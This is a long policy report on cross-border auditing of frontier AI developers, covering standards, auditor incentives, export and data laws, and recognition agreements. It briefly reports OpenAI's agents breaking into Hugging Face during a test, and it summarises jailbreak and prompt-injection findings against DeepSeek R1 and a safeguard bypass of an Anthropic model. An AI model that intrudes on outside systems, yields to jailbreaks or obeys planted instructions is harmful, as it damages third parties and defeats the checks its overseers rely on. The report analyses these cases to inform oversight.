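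The case does not fit neatly on the four-level scale. METR saw raw records that a level 1 auditor would rarely get, but it spent days on a single incident, while a level 2 auditor would spend months examining the company. The report would be useful evidence, but not proof, for a foreign government that suspected OpenAI of covering up a deliberate attack.

### Which standards could auditors use now?

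An audit also needs a standard to measure the company against. Some existing standards test how a company manages risk, which is easier to certify than whether a particular model is dangerous.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certified company has shown that it has a system for assigning responsibility, assessing risks and correcting problems. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for the bodies that issue these certificates. Its public table of contents lists rules on conflicts of interest, auditors' competence, audit length, remote audits and withdrawing certificates. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) calls this a new certification market, which is why the standard specifies what certifiers must know about AI.

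These rules should make certificates more consistent. But a certificate does not show how any model performed, so a company with an excellent procedure for assessing risks could be certified and still release a model that helps people make weapons.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for general-purpose AI, covers both the process and the model. According to the Commission, the safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The chapter requires them to evaluate a model throughout its life, usually with methods at least as good as the current state of the art.

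The code also requires companies to have qualified outsiders assess the model. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), these outsiders should get access to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. A company can skip the outside assessment if it has shown that the model is as safe as an earlier one, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find an evaluator and failed. As long as qualified evaluators are scarce, the second exception could apply often. Charnock and colleagues add that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

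Companies may show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, the law behind the code, in ways other than following the code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, for instance by demanding access to a model.

The third possibility is to audit whether a company follows its own safety framework. A template from METR (2025), written to match the European code, has sections on model evaluations, outside assessors, and who is responsible for which risks. But each company sets its own danger threshold, as under the Seoul commitments.

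| Standard | What it tests | Does it require tests of the model? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's management process | It does not set a pass mark for dangerous abilities | A good process can still produce a dangerous model |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The body that certifies the company | No | Says nothing directly about the company |
| EU code, safety chapter | Both process and model | Yes, usually with outside evaluators | Exceptions; vague terms of access |
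| Company safety framework | Usually both | Yes, by the company's own choice of tests | The company sets the threshold |

To check the weapons-test rule described earlier, an auditor would need the model evaluations required by the code or by a company's framework, and a threshold that applies to everyone. An ISO certificate could add some confidence that the company will keep following its procedures after the auditor leaves. A foreign government still might not accept any of these results.

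### What happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors?

Most auditors work for the company they audit, and an auditor known to be strict may lose customers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in Gujarat, India, where factories with a high risk of pollution had to submit a yearly environmental audit.

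Under the existing system, factories chose and paid their own auditors. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, well below the estimated cost of doing the work properly, and many auditors apparently did not take all the measurements. This happened despite rules that barred auditors from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator take away the licence of anyone who filed false reports.

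The researchers randomly put 233 of 473 factories in two industrial regions under new rules. Each of these factories got a randomly chosen auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

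Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for dust and soot, but when the engineers measured again, 59 per cent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80 per cent.

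Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come simply from hiring more honest firms.

Factories with the new audits also polluted less, with average readings 0.21 standard deviations lower, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, whom the regulator punished most severely. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules also account for part of the average difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

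The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. However, reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would work well alone. For example, an auditor paid a fixed fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements.

This is strong evidence that letting companies choose and pay their auditors can corrupt audits, although it comes from factories, not AI companies. It suggests that disclosure rules and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and the companies they audit may not be enough to protect AI audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend both, and also say that lead auditors should own no shares in the company and that payment must never depend on the result. But they accept that these measures are not enough while an auditor's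 next contract may depend on a favourable report, and they called for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors.

AI companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the auditors. But few experts are available, and many of them own shares in AI companies. By comparison, Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Two rival governments would also have to agree on who runs the fund, because neither would trust a list of auditors the other had drawn up.

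Repeat checks would have to be more frequent as well. If inspectors repeat one audit in five at random, an auditor who falsifies ten has about an 89 per cent chance of having at least one checked. An AI auditor might do only three large audits a year, and if it falsified all three, the chance would be 49 per cent. To reach 89 per cent, inspectors would have to repeat more than half of all audits. Repeating a model test is fairly straightforward, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether a company's managers take safety seriously.

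Auditors paid from an independent source would still depend on companies for access. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it could see the company's records only by invitation and worried about discouraging future invitations. In Gujarat, by contrast, a factory that failed to submit an audit risked losing its water and electricity, though about three in ten still filed nothing in a typical year. A common fund for AI audits would therefore achieve little unless companies also had a legal duty to let auditors in.

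## What stops auditors from working across borders?

A government can block a foreign audit of an AI company even when the company agrees to it. American export controls, Chinese data laws and European privacy rules each restrict something a thorough audit needs. Governments can make exceptions, though, and China made a large one in 2022, when the United States was threatening to remove Chinese companies from its stock exchanges.

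### Four requests from a foreign auditor

Suppose a British auditor wants to check whether an American developer has followed the weapons-test rule described earlier, and an American auditor wants to check a Chinese developer. Each auditor asks for the model's weights, training records, users' conversations and staff interviews.

Export controls may block a foreign auditor's request for a model's weights. Under section 734.13 of the US Export Administration Regulations, a company that reveals controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". An American developer could therefore break the law by showing the weights to a foreign auditor in its own office.

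It is unclear when model weights count as export-controlled. The Biden administration put some on the control list, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule (Just Security). The department can still restrict a single company's model by sending an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

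The British auditor would run less legal risk by asking the model questions over the internet. The weights then stay on American servers, and only the use of the model crosses the border, as Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Rozenshtein finds it far from clear that such use is an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. American law is therefore probably most permissive about this kind of access, although auditors learn less from it than from any other kind.

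China also controls exports of technology. In 2020, while the US government was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China added personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export licence. It could also add the weights of closed language models.

China's Data Security Law of 2021 could block the American auditor's request for training records. Article 36 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body without official approval. Fines can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000), and officials can revoke the company's business licence. A private auditor may not count as a law enforcement body, but one who reports to a foreign regulator might. A company also needs clearance from the internet regulator before it sends "important data" to anyone abroad. Since 2024, companies have been able to assume that their data is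 not "important" unless officials have told them so or published the category.

China's law on state secrets is vaguer. Article 13 covers secrets in science and technology whose disclosure could harm the country's security or interests. An engineer at the Chinese developer could hardly tell whether a record of a training run counted as a secret, so the safest choice would be to hand over nothing.

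An American developer would worry more about trade secrets. Under US law (18 U.S.C. § 1839), information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A developer that showed its training methods to an auditor without a strict confidentiality agreement could lose trade secret status for them. Even with an agreement, it might struggle to enforce an American judgment against someone who leaked the methods abroad.

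Some test results are classified as well. American officials have tested AI models' knowledge of nuclear weapons using information they cannot publish. Executive Order 13526 restricts classified information to people who have a security clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a need to know. A foreign auditor would normally have to accept a summary unless the two governments had agreed to share such material.

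Users' conversations contain names, illnesses and other personal details. If the users live in the European Union, Chapter V of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company send their data abroad only if the data stays adequately protected there. The European Commission has approved Britain and some other destinations. To send data to a country without approval, such as China, the company usually has to sign standard contract terms with the recipient and check that local law would not stop the recipient from following them.

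Even viewing the data from abroad counts as a transfer. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could open European users' data remotely and TikTok had not shown that the data was adequately protected. A foreign authority could order a transfer, but under Article 48 of the GDPR the order would have force in the EU only if it rested on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. An auditor could avoid most of these problems by running its software on the developer's computers in Europe and taking away only totals.

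The United States has a narrower rule aimed at rivals. Since April 2025, a Justice Department regulation (28 CFR Part 202) has prohibited or restricted deals that give China, or people and companies under its control, access to sensitive data on large numbers of Americans. The rule would probably cover a Chinese auditor who wanted an American chatbot's logs.

An interview can also be a deemed export if the engineer explains controlled technology. Interviews can be dangerous in China, which widened its Counter-Espionage Law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security and interests. That March, before the change, police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five Chinese employees for about two years.

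American employees who report wrongdoing have some protection, but much less if they report it to a foreigner. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833, a person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official to report a suspected crime, but the statute does not list foreign auditors among the permitted recipients.

Auditors also risk being sued or prosecuted. Trying to bypass a model's safeguards may violate the developer's terms of use or a computer crime law, and a test can harm outsiders, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbours", legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. A safe harbour in one country would not bind prosecutors in another, so a cross-border audit would need one in each country.

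### How Washington cut off two models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

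The government had learned that an Amazon researcher had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method could turn Fable into a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other companies' public models could also find. It also said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis was plausible for the weights but much weaker for a ban on all foreign use. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented.

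Foreign evaluators almost certainly lost access too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but the order made no known exception for friendly governments. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that Britain asked for an exception and that the answer was "zero chance". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it.

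The first relaxation of the licence requirement did not help testers who worked for foreign governments. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted listed trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Chatham House says that all the organisations were American. A British citizen could therefore use Mythos 5 as an employee of one of them, but not as a tester for the British government.

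The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) shows that AISI was testing Mythos 5 again in July. The interruption lasted only a few weeks, but it came without warning, and an inspecting party relying on continuous access to a model would have lost it for reasons unrelated to the inspection.

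### Can foreign testers see American models before release?

The American government has meanwhile arranged to see new models first. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order on 2 June asked developers to submit advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing or pre-clearance, but that the directive to Anthropic ten days later amounted to such a requirement.

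American officials settled the details of the framework with companies in August but have published little about them. The Center for American Progress, which considers the framework voluntary "in name only", says it covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that it applies only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. A foreign government therefore cannot tell what the American tests cover or what result would delay a release.

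OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models in June at the US government's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, telling staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a later CNBC report that the government also had to approve which companies and agencies got early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

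On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The Financial Times reported that this had never happened with a major model before, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official's reason: "Because they're American companies". The official also said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models.

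The White House withdrew the request in October, the Telegraph reported. Developers could again give models to AISI before release without displeasing the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

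Britain's AISI may have more capacity to test AI models than its American counterpart, as Miles Brundage argued when the Mythos 5.1 news came out, and a second team can catch what the first one missed. But AISI tests American models only when the developer volunteers them and the US government does not object. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that such an institute "has no teeth" and called for compulsory testing. Britain could require tests by law for models sold there, but it could not overrule an American export order.

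### What can the European Union demand?

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Article 2). Under Article 54, a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it to keep the technical documents and answer to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A representative who has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why. Developers of open models do not have to appoint a representative unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models.

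| Article | Power over the developer of a general-purpose model |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information needed to check compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with the help of independent experts if necessary, through remote access or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" |
| 93 | Require the developer to comply or to reduce a serious systemic risk, and to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
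| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can open an evaluation only if it finds that the documents are insufficient to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. Its request must state the legal basis, the reasons and a deadline. Article 92 does not mention weights, so a developer might argue that remote access is enough.

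European officials can't search an office in California, but they can fine a company for refusing access. A developer with yearly sales of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. If it did not pay, member states could try to seize its assets in Europe, and the Commission could order the model off the market there. The threat works only on a company that wants to sell in Europe, and a Chinese developer with few European customers might prefer leaving to granting access.

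The fines became available only in August 2026, so courts have not had time to rule on a contested demand. A conflict with Washington would be the hardest case. If the United States again forbade foreigners to use a model while the Commission demanded access to it, the developer would have to break either American or EU law. A wilful breach of American export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, so the company would probably obey Washington and withdraw the model from Europe. That would protect the EU from that one product, but the Commission would learn nothing more about it.

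The AI Act also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. The AI Office would therefore have trouble demanding access to an unreleased model such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

### How American inspectors got into Chinese audit firms

The closest precedent for a cross-border AI audit comes from accounting. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies on American stock exchanges. Foreign audit firms had to register and accept inspection too. More than 50 other jurisdictions eventually let the inspectors in, but China refused.

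The Chinese government argued that foreign inspections infringed its sovereignty and that audit papers might contain state secrets. Many of the listed companies were state-owned, and their auditors' files could include details of oil reserves or government contracts. Rules issued in 2009 required the papers to stay in China and said that Chinese regulators should lead any inspection.

The United States first put pressure on the audit firms. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting networks, which had refused to hand over papers on companies suspected of fraud. The firms replied that they would be punished under Chinese law if they did. In 2014 a judge at the SEC barred four of them for six months from auditing American-listed companies. They appealed, and a year later each settled for $500,000. A 2013 agreement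 let the PCAOB request documents for its investigations through Chinese regulators but did not provide for inspections.

China then tightened its restrictions. Article 177 of its revised Securities Law, in force from March 2020, prohibits foreign regulators from gathering evidence in China directly and forbids anyone to send securities documents abroad without approval. A month later Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that staff had invented sales of about 2.2 billion yuan ($310 million).

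The scandal helped unite Congress behind the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which Donald Trump signed in December 2020. The act required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government prevented the PCAOB from inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut the period to two years. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that it could not inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong, which started the countdown to a trading ban for about 200 companies.

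China signed an agreement with the PCAOB on 26 August 2022. It allowed inspectors to choose any firm and any audit without consulting Chinese officials, see complete, unredacted audit papers, keep the information they needed, and question all the staff involved. They could view some sensitive items, such as personal data, but not take copies. Two weeks earlier, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They gave commercial reasons, but their departure also kept some of China's most sensitive future audits away from the inspectors.

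More than 30 PCAOB staff then worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks. They examined four audits by KPMG Huazhen and four by PwC Hong Kong, and found serious deficiencies in all four of KPMG Huazhen's and three of PwC Hong Kong's. In each of these seven, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The companies' accounts may still have been accurate, but investors had been relying on opinions that the auditors could not justify. The PCAOB called the results unacceptable, but said they were not unexpected for firms facing their first inspection.

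In December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its finding against China, which ended the threat of a trading ban. The following year it fined three Chinese audit firms a total of $7.9 million, mostly because staff at two PwC firms had shared answers to training tests. The 2022 decision still appears to stand. If China obstructed inspections again, the PCAOB could issue a new finding and restart the countdown to a ban, which now lasts two years.

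The dispute shows that China will let foreign inspectors see papers it once described as secret if the consequences of refusing are serious enough. The US law also clearly required complete access by a deadline, which made it hard for either side to present a partial concession as success. American negotiators had sought access for well over a decade without such a law.

The same pressure would be hard to apply to AI. The 200 companies wanted American investors, but many Chinese AI developers could do without American customers, and the leading American developers do not sell their models in China. Model weights are also more valuable than audit files, so an AI agreement would need something more like the sealed room described earlier than a reading room in Hong Kong.

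### Testing a rival's model without permission

Auditors do not have to negotiate access to a model whose weights are public. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so DeepSeek could not refuse the tests or see the questions.

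CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 sets of tests. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material.

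These are useful facts about the downloaded files, and anyone with the hardware can repeat the tests, but CAISI learned much less about the company. As with any test of a single model, it could not see DeepSeek's training data or any private models. It also could not tell whether DeepSeek had tested the model for dangerous abilities before release, or whether the company's own chatbot ran the same weights with extra filters.

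DeepSeek does not appear to have answered the evaluation publicly, but it had made the point about filters two weeks earlier, in a *Nature* paper on R1. DeepSeek's researchers rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as an older version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said the model was much safer when combined with the company's risk control system. This is a reasonable defence of the chatbot, but not of the downloaded model, because anyone who runs that model can leave the filters out.

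Chinese officials also had reasons to distrust CAISI. It belongs to the department that enforces export controls against China, and Lutnick presented the results as proof of American dominance. The evaluation counted how often the models repeated what CAISI considered misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, which has little to do with whether a model is dangerous. A narrower test by a body that neither government controlled would have been more persuasive to Chinese officials.

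China cannot test the leading American models in the same way. OpenAI has published the weights of some smaller models but not of its best ones, and Anthropic has not published the weights of any Claude model. Neither company offers its services in China, so a Chinese evaluator could query their models only by getting around the companies' restrictions or finding a foreign partner with access.

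## How can one country accept another country's audit?

A country can accept a foreign audit without repeating it if it has already checked that the auditors are competent and can still send its own inspectors when something looks wrong. Governments have such agreements for medicines and medical devices, but even friendly countries took between five and 21 years to make them work. No such agreement appears to exist for advanced AI.

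### What makes a foreign certificate credible?

Suppose a British laboratory tests an American model under the weapons-test rule described earlier and certifies that it passed. A Japanese official who receives the certificate needs to know what the model had to do to pass and whether the laboratory was competent to judge.

Countries deal with this through a chain of checks. A common standard sets out the test and the pass mark, and the laboratory applies it. An accreditation body, usually one per country, examines the laboratory's procedures and watches its staff at work. Accreditation bodies from other countries review that body in the same way every few years. If it passes, they treat its accreditations as equal to their own, so the Japanese official can rely on a laboratory that no Japanese inspector has visited.

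American and Chinese accreditation bodies both already belong to worldwide arrangements of this kind, which cover laboratory tests and management certificates for ordinary goods. AI lacks a common standard for dangerous models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the twenty governments it studied regulate similar subjects but differ in nearly everything else. Seventeen of them define which general-purpose AI their rules cover, but only the European Union and South Korea base that definition on a property of the model itself, with a numerical threshold. A model that needs an audit in South Korea may therefore need none elsewhere.

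Accepting a foreign test result is a smaller step than accepting foreign rules. Japan could let the British laboratory test the model against Japan's own limit, which would save the developer a second round of tests and leave Japanese law unchanged. If Japan agreed that any model meeting the British limit was safe enough, Britain would in effect be setting Japan's safety level. Rivals are more likely to accept each other's test results than each other's rules, but they would still have to trust the laboratory.

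### One audit for five regulators

Makers of medical devices such as pacemakers can use the Medical Device Single Audit Program to satisfy regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States with one audit. A private auditing organisation visits the maker every year. DNV's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*, a page by one of these organisations, explains that auditors check the maker against ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management, and against each country's own rules. The regulators therefore don't have to treat one another's rules as equivalent. According to Emergo by UL, the audit has to cover every member country where the maker sells the device, so the maker can't leave out an inconvenient one.

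Regulators also check the auditors. They visit the auditing organisations' head offices, accompany their auditors on audits and read their reports. An auditor who finds a very serious fault or suspects fraud must tell the regulators within five working days.

Officials began work on the programme in 2012 and started a three-year pilot in 2014. They wanted 330 manufacturers to join by the end of 2016 but had only 45 at the halfway point, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Report*. The auditors had done about ten audits by late July 2015, RAPS reported. Applications rose quickly once the programme became fully operational in January 2017, according to Medtech Insight's *More Manufacturers Sign Up For Single Audits As MDSAP Becomes Operational*. Canada helped by making the audit compulsory from 2019 for most devices sold there. The other four members accept the audit but do not require it.

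The shared audit mostly replaces routine inspections of companies whose devices are already on sale. McCarty (2025), in *Little interest shown in premarket use of MDSAP audits*, reports that few want to use the audit before a device is approved. An AI agreement would need to cover models before release, because the weapons-test rule applies then.

Britain and South Korea expressed interest in full membership of the programme at a meeting in Kyoto in June 2026, according to MedTech Europe's *Call to manufacturers* (2026).

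### Two governments that trust each other's inspectors

The European Union and the United States went further for medicines. Each accepts the other's government inspections of factories in the other's territory, including the judgements inspectors make under their own side's manufacturing rules.

The European Union and the United States first agreed to recognise each other's pharmaceutical inspections in 1998, but the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026) says the agreement was "never fully implemented". They tried again after years of joint pilot projects. This time the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assessed the inspectors of every EU member state separately, which took five years according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*. Recognition began in November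 2017 with a handful of countries. Germany, which has one of the world's largest drug industries, was not recognised until June 2019, and Slovakia, the last member state, followed two weeks later. European importers could then stop retesting batches of American medicines that had already passed their tests in the United States.

Even after the agreement succeeded with one product, extending it to the next was slow. The FDA recognised 16 countries' inspectors for veterinary medicines in May 2023 and took another three years to recognise the other 11. The agreement still does not cover human vaccines, and both sides keep the right to inspect any factory in the other's territory at any time.

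| | Medical Device Single Audit Program | EU-US medicines agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Private auditors | Government inspectors |
| Whose rules they apply | An international standard plus the rules of each country where the maker sells | Their own, which the other side accepts as equivalent |
| Who checks the inspectors | The five regulators together | The other side's regulator |
| Time to full operation | 5 years (2012–2017) | 21 years for human medicines (1998–2019) |
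| What each country still decides | Whether to allow the device; when to make extra inspections | Whether to allow the medicine; when to make extra inspections |

EMA says that since October 2025 European regulators may also rely, case by case, on FDA inspections outside the EU and the United States. According to its page on the EU agreement, the FDA has similar agreements with Switzerland and Britain, but those are also friendly countries.

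For AI, the most useful feature of both arrangements is that regulators approve inspectors rather than individual inspections. Developers release new models every few months, so a government could not negotiate over whether each test should be accepted. But if approving AI inspectors took the five years that the FDA needed in Europe, an effort started now would finish at the end of 2031. The single-audit programme is easier to copy, because countries with very different AI laws could each add their own requirements to a shared audit.

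### How one bad certificate spread across Europe

When several countries rely on the same certificate, an auditor's mistake also affects all of them. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants across Europe with a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. EU law let PIP choose and pay an auditor in any member state, and every other member state had to accept the certificate.

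PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone that nobody had approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, but they always announced their visits in advance, so staff hid the evidence. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had noticed how often the implants ruptured, and the company's founder later went to prison. Several hundred thousand women around the world had already received the implants by 2010.

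TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it too, and that its job was to check PIP's quality system and design documents, not the implants. The EU's Court of Justice partly agreed in 2017, ruling that such auditors had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on signs that something was wrong. A German patient lost her case against TÜV Rheinland, while an appeal court in Paris found the auditor negligent in 2021. Patients' chances of compensation therefore depended on where they sued.

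American inspectors had visited PIP in 2000, when it wanted to sell a different, saline-filled implant in the United States. The FDA sent the company a public warning about serious manufacturing faults. Those faults did not involve the industrial silicone, so the Americans might have missed the fraud as well. But the warning would have given European regulators a good reason for a surprise visit.

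Relying on one country's audit can make a hidden violation less likely to be found. If three countries each audit a company independently, and each has a 40 per cent chance of finding the violation, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one of them will find it. If they all accept one country's audit, the chance falls to 40 per cent. They could recover some of the loss by putting the money they save into a better audit, or by re-auditing a random sample of companies, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

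European law now requires auditors of medical devices to make at least one unannounced visit every five years. That would be far too rare for AI, since a developer could train and retire several generations of models between visits.

### What does Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allow?

The AI Act lets foreign auditors certify some AI systems for the European market. Under Article 39, an assessment body outside the EU may do the same work as a European one if the EU has an agreement with its country. The body must also meet the requirements of Article 31 or reach an equivalent level of compliance. Article 31 requires independence from the developers it assesses, competent staff, confidentiality, cybersecurity and liability insurance.

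Under a recital to the Act, the European Commission should seek such agreements, but it does not appear to have concluded any. The EU's older recognition agreements cover listed groups of products, such as telecoms equipment and medicines, so approval under one of them does not allow a laboratory to certify AI.

Even with an agreement, Article 39 would not help with the weapons-test rule, because it applies to "high-risk" systems, such as AI in medical devices or software that identifies people by their faces. Developers of most other high-risk systems may assess their own systems. The AI Office oversees general-purpose models, like those behind leading chatbots. It could take a foreign institute's test results into account but does not have to accept them.

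### Could an international body certify whole countries?

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying governments instead of companies. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. National regulators would still supervise their own companies.

The proposal borrows from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and other governments act on the standards it sets. The United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short of those standards. China accepts foreign pilots' licences only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's. Rivals can therefore share safety rules when each wants foreign aircraft in its airspace to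 be safe.

In the same way, a certified country would refuse to import products that used AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries AI chips. Trager and colleagues suggest that the standards could require licences for models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP and for data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. They expected the computing threshold to need adjusting, and Grok 4 has since been trained with about 500 times that amount.

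Governments often fail to punish violations because each would rather leave the cost to others. A country could therefore be required to write the trade restrictions into its law before it received a certificate. The restrictions would then apply automatically unless a government acted to stop them. But Trager and colleagues concede that the system might collapse if a few large markets left. The threat would also be weak between the United States and China, because their leading developers already do little business in each other's countries. A ban on AI products is also harder to enforce at a border than a ban on aircraft.

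Another objection is that international staff might learn a developer's methods, as some governments are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues reply that a country with leading developers would inspect them itself, so foreign inspectors would not enter the developers' offices. They admit that the standards could still reveal something about how the best models work. They also accept a further objection, that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear exports. In response, they suggest reserving board seats for the most advanced AI countries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, or starting with a smaller group. The organisation could also offer to inspect companies on behalf of poorer countries.

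Letting only American officials inspect American companies would help protect the companies' secrets, but China would then have to rely on the government it suspects. An international auditor could confirm that the American regulator has good laws, enough staff and a record of imposing fines, and still not know whether the regulator is ignoring a secret project that the White House supports. The scheme also leaves out military AI. It would work best for countries whose governments want the rules enforced but lack the means, and much less well for a government that plans to cheat.

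### Do government testers get the same results?

Before countries can accept each other's AI tests, their testers need to get similar results from the same model. A network of government AI institutes has tried this three times. It was founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

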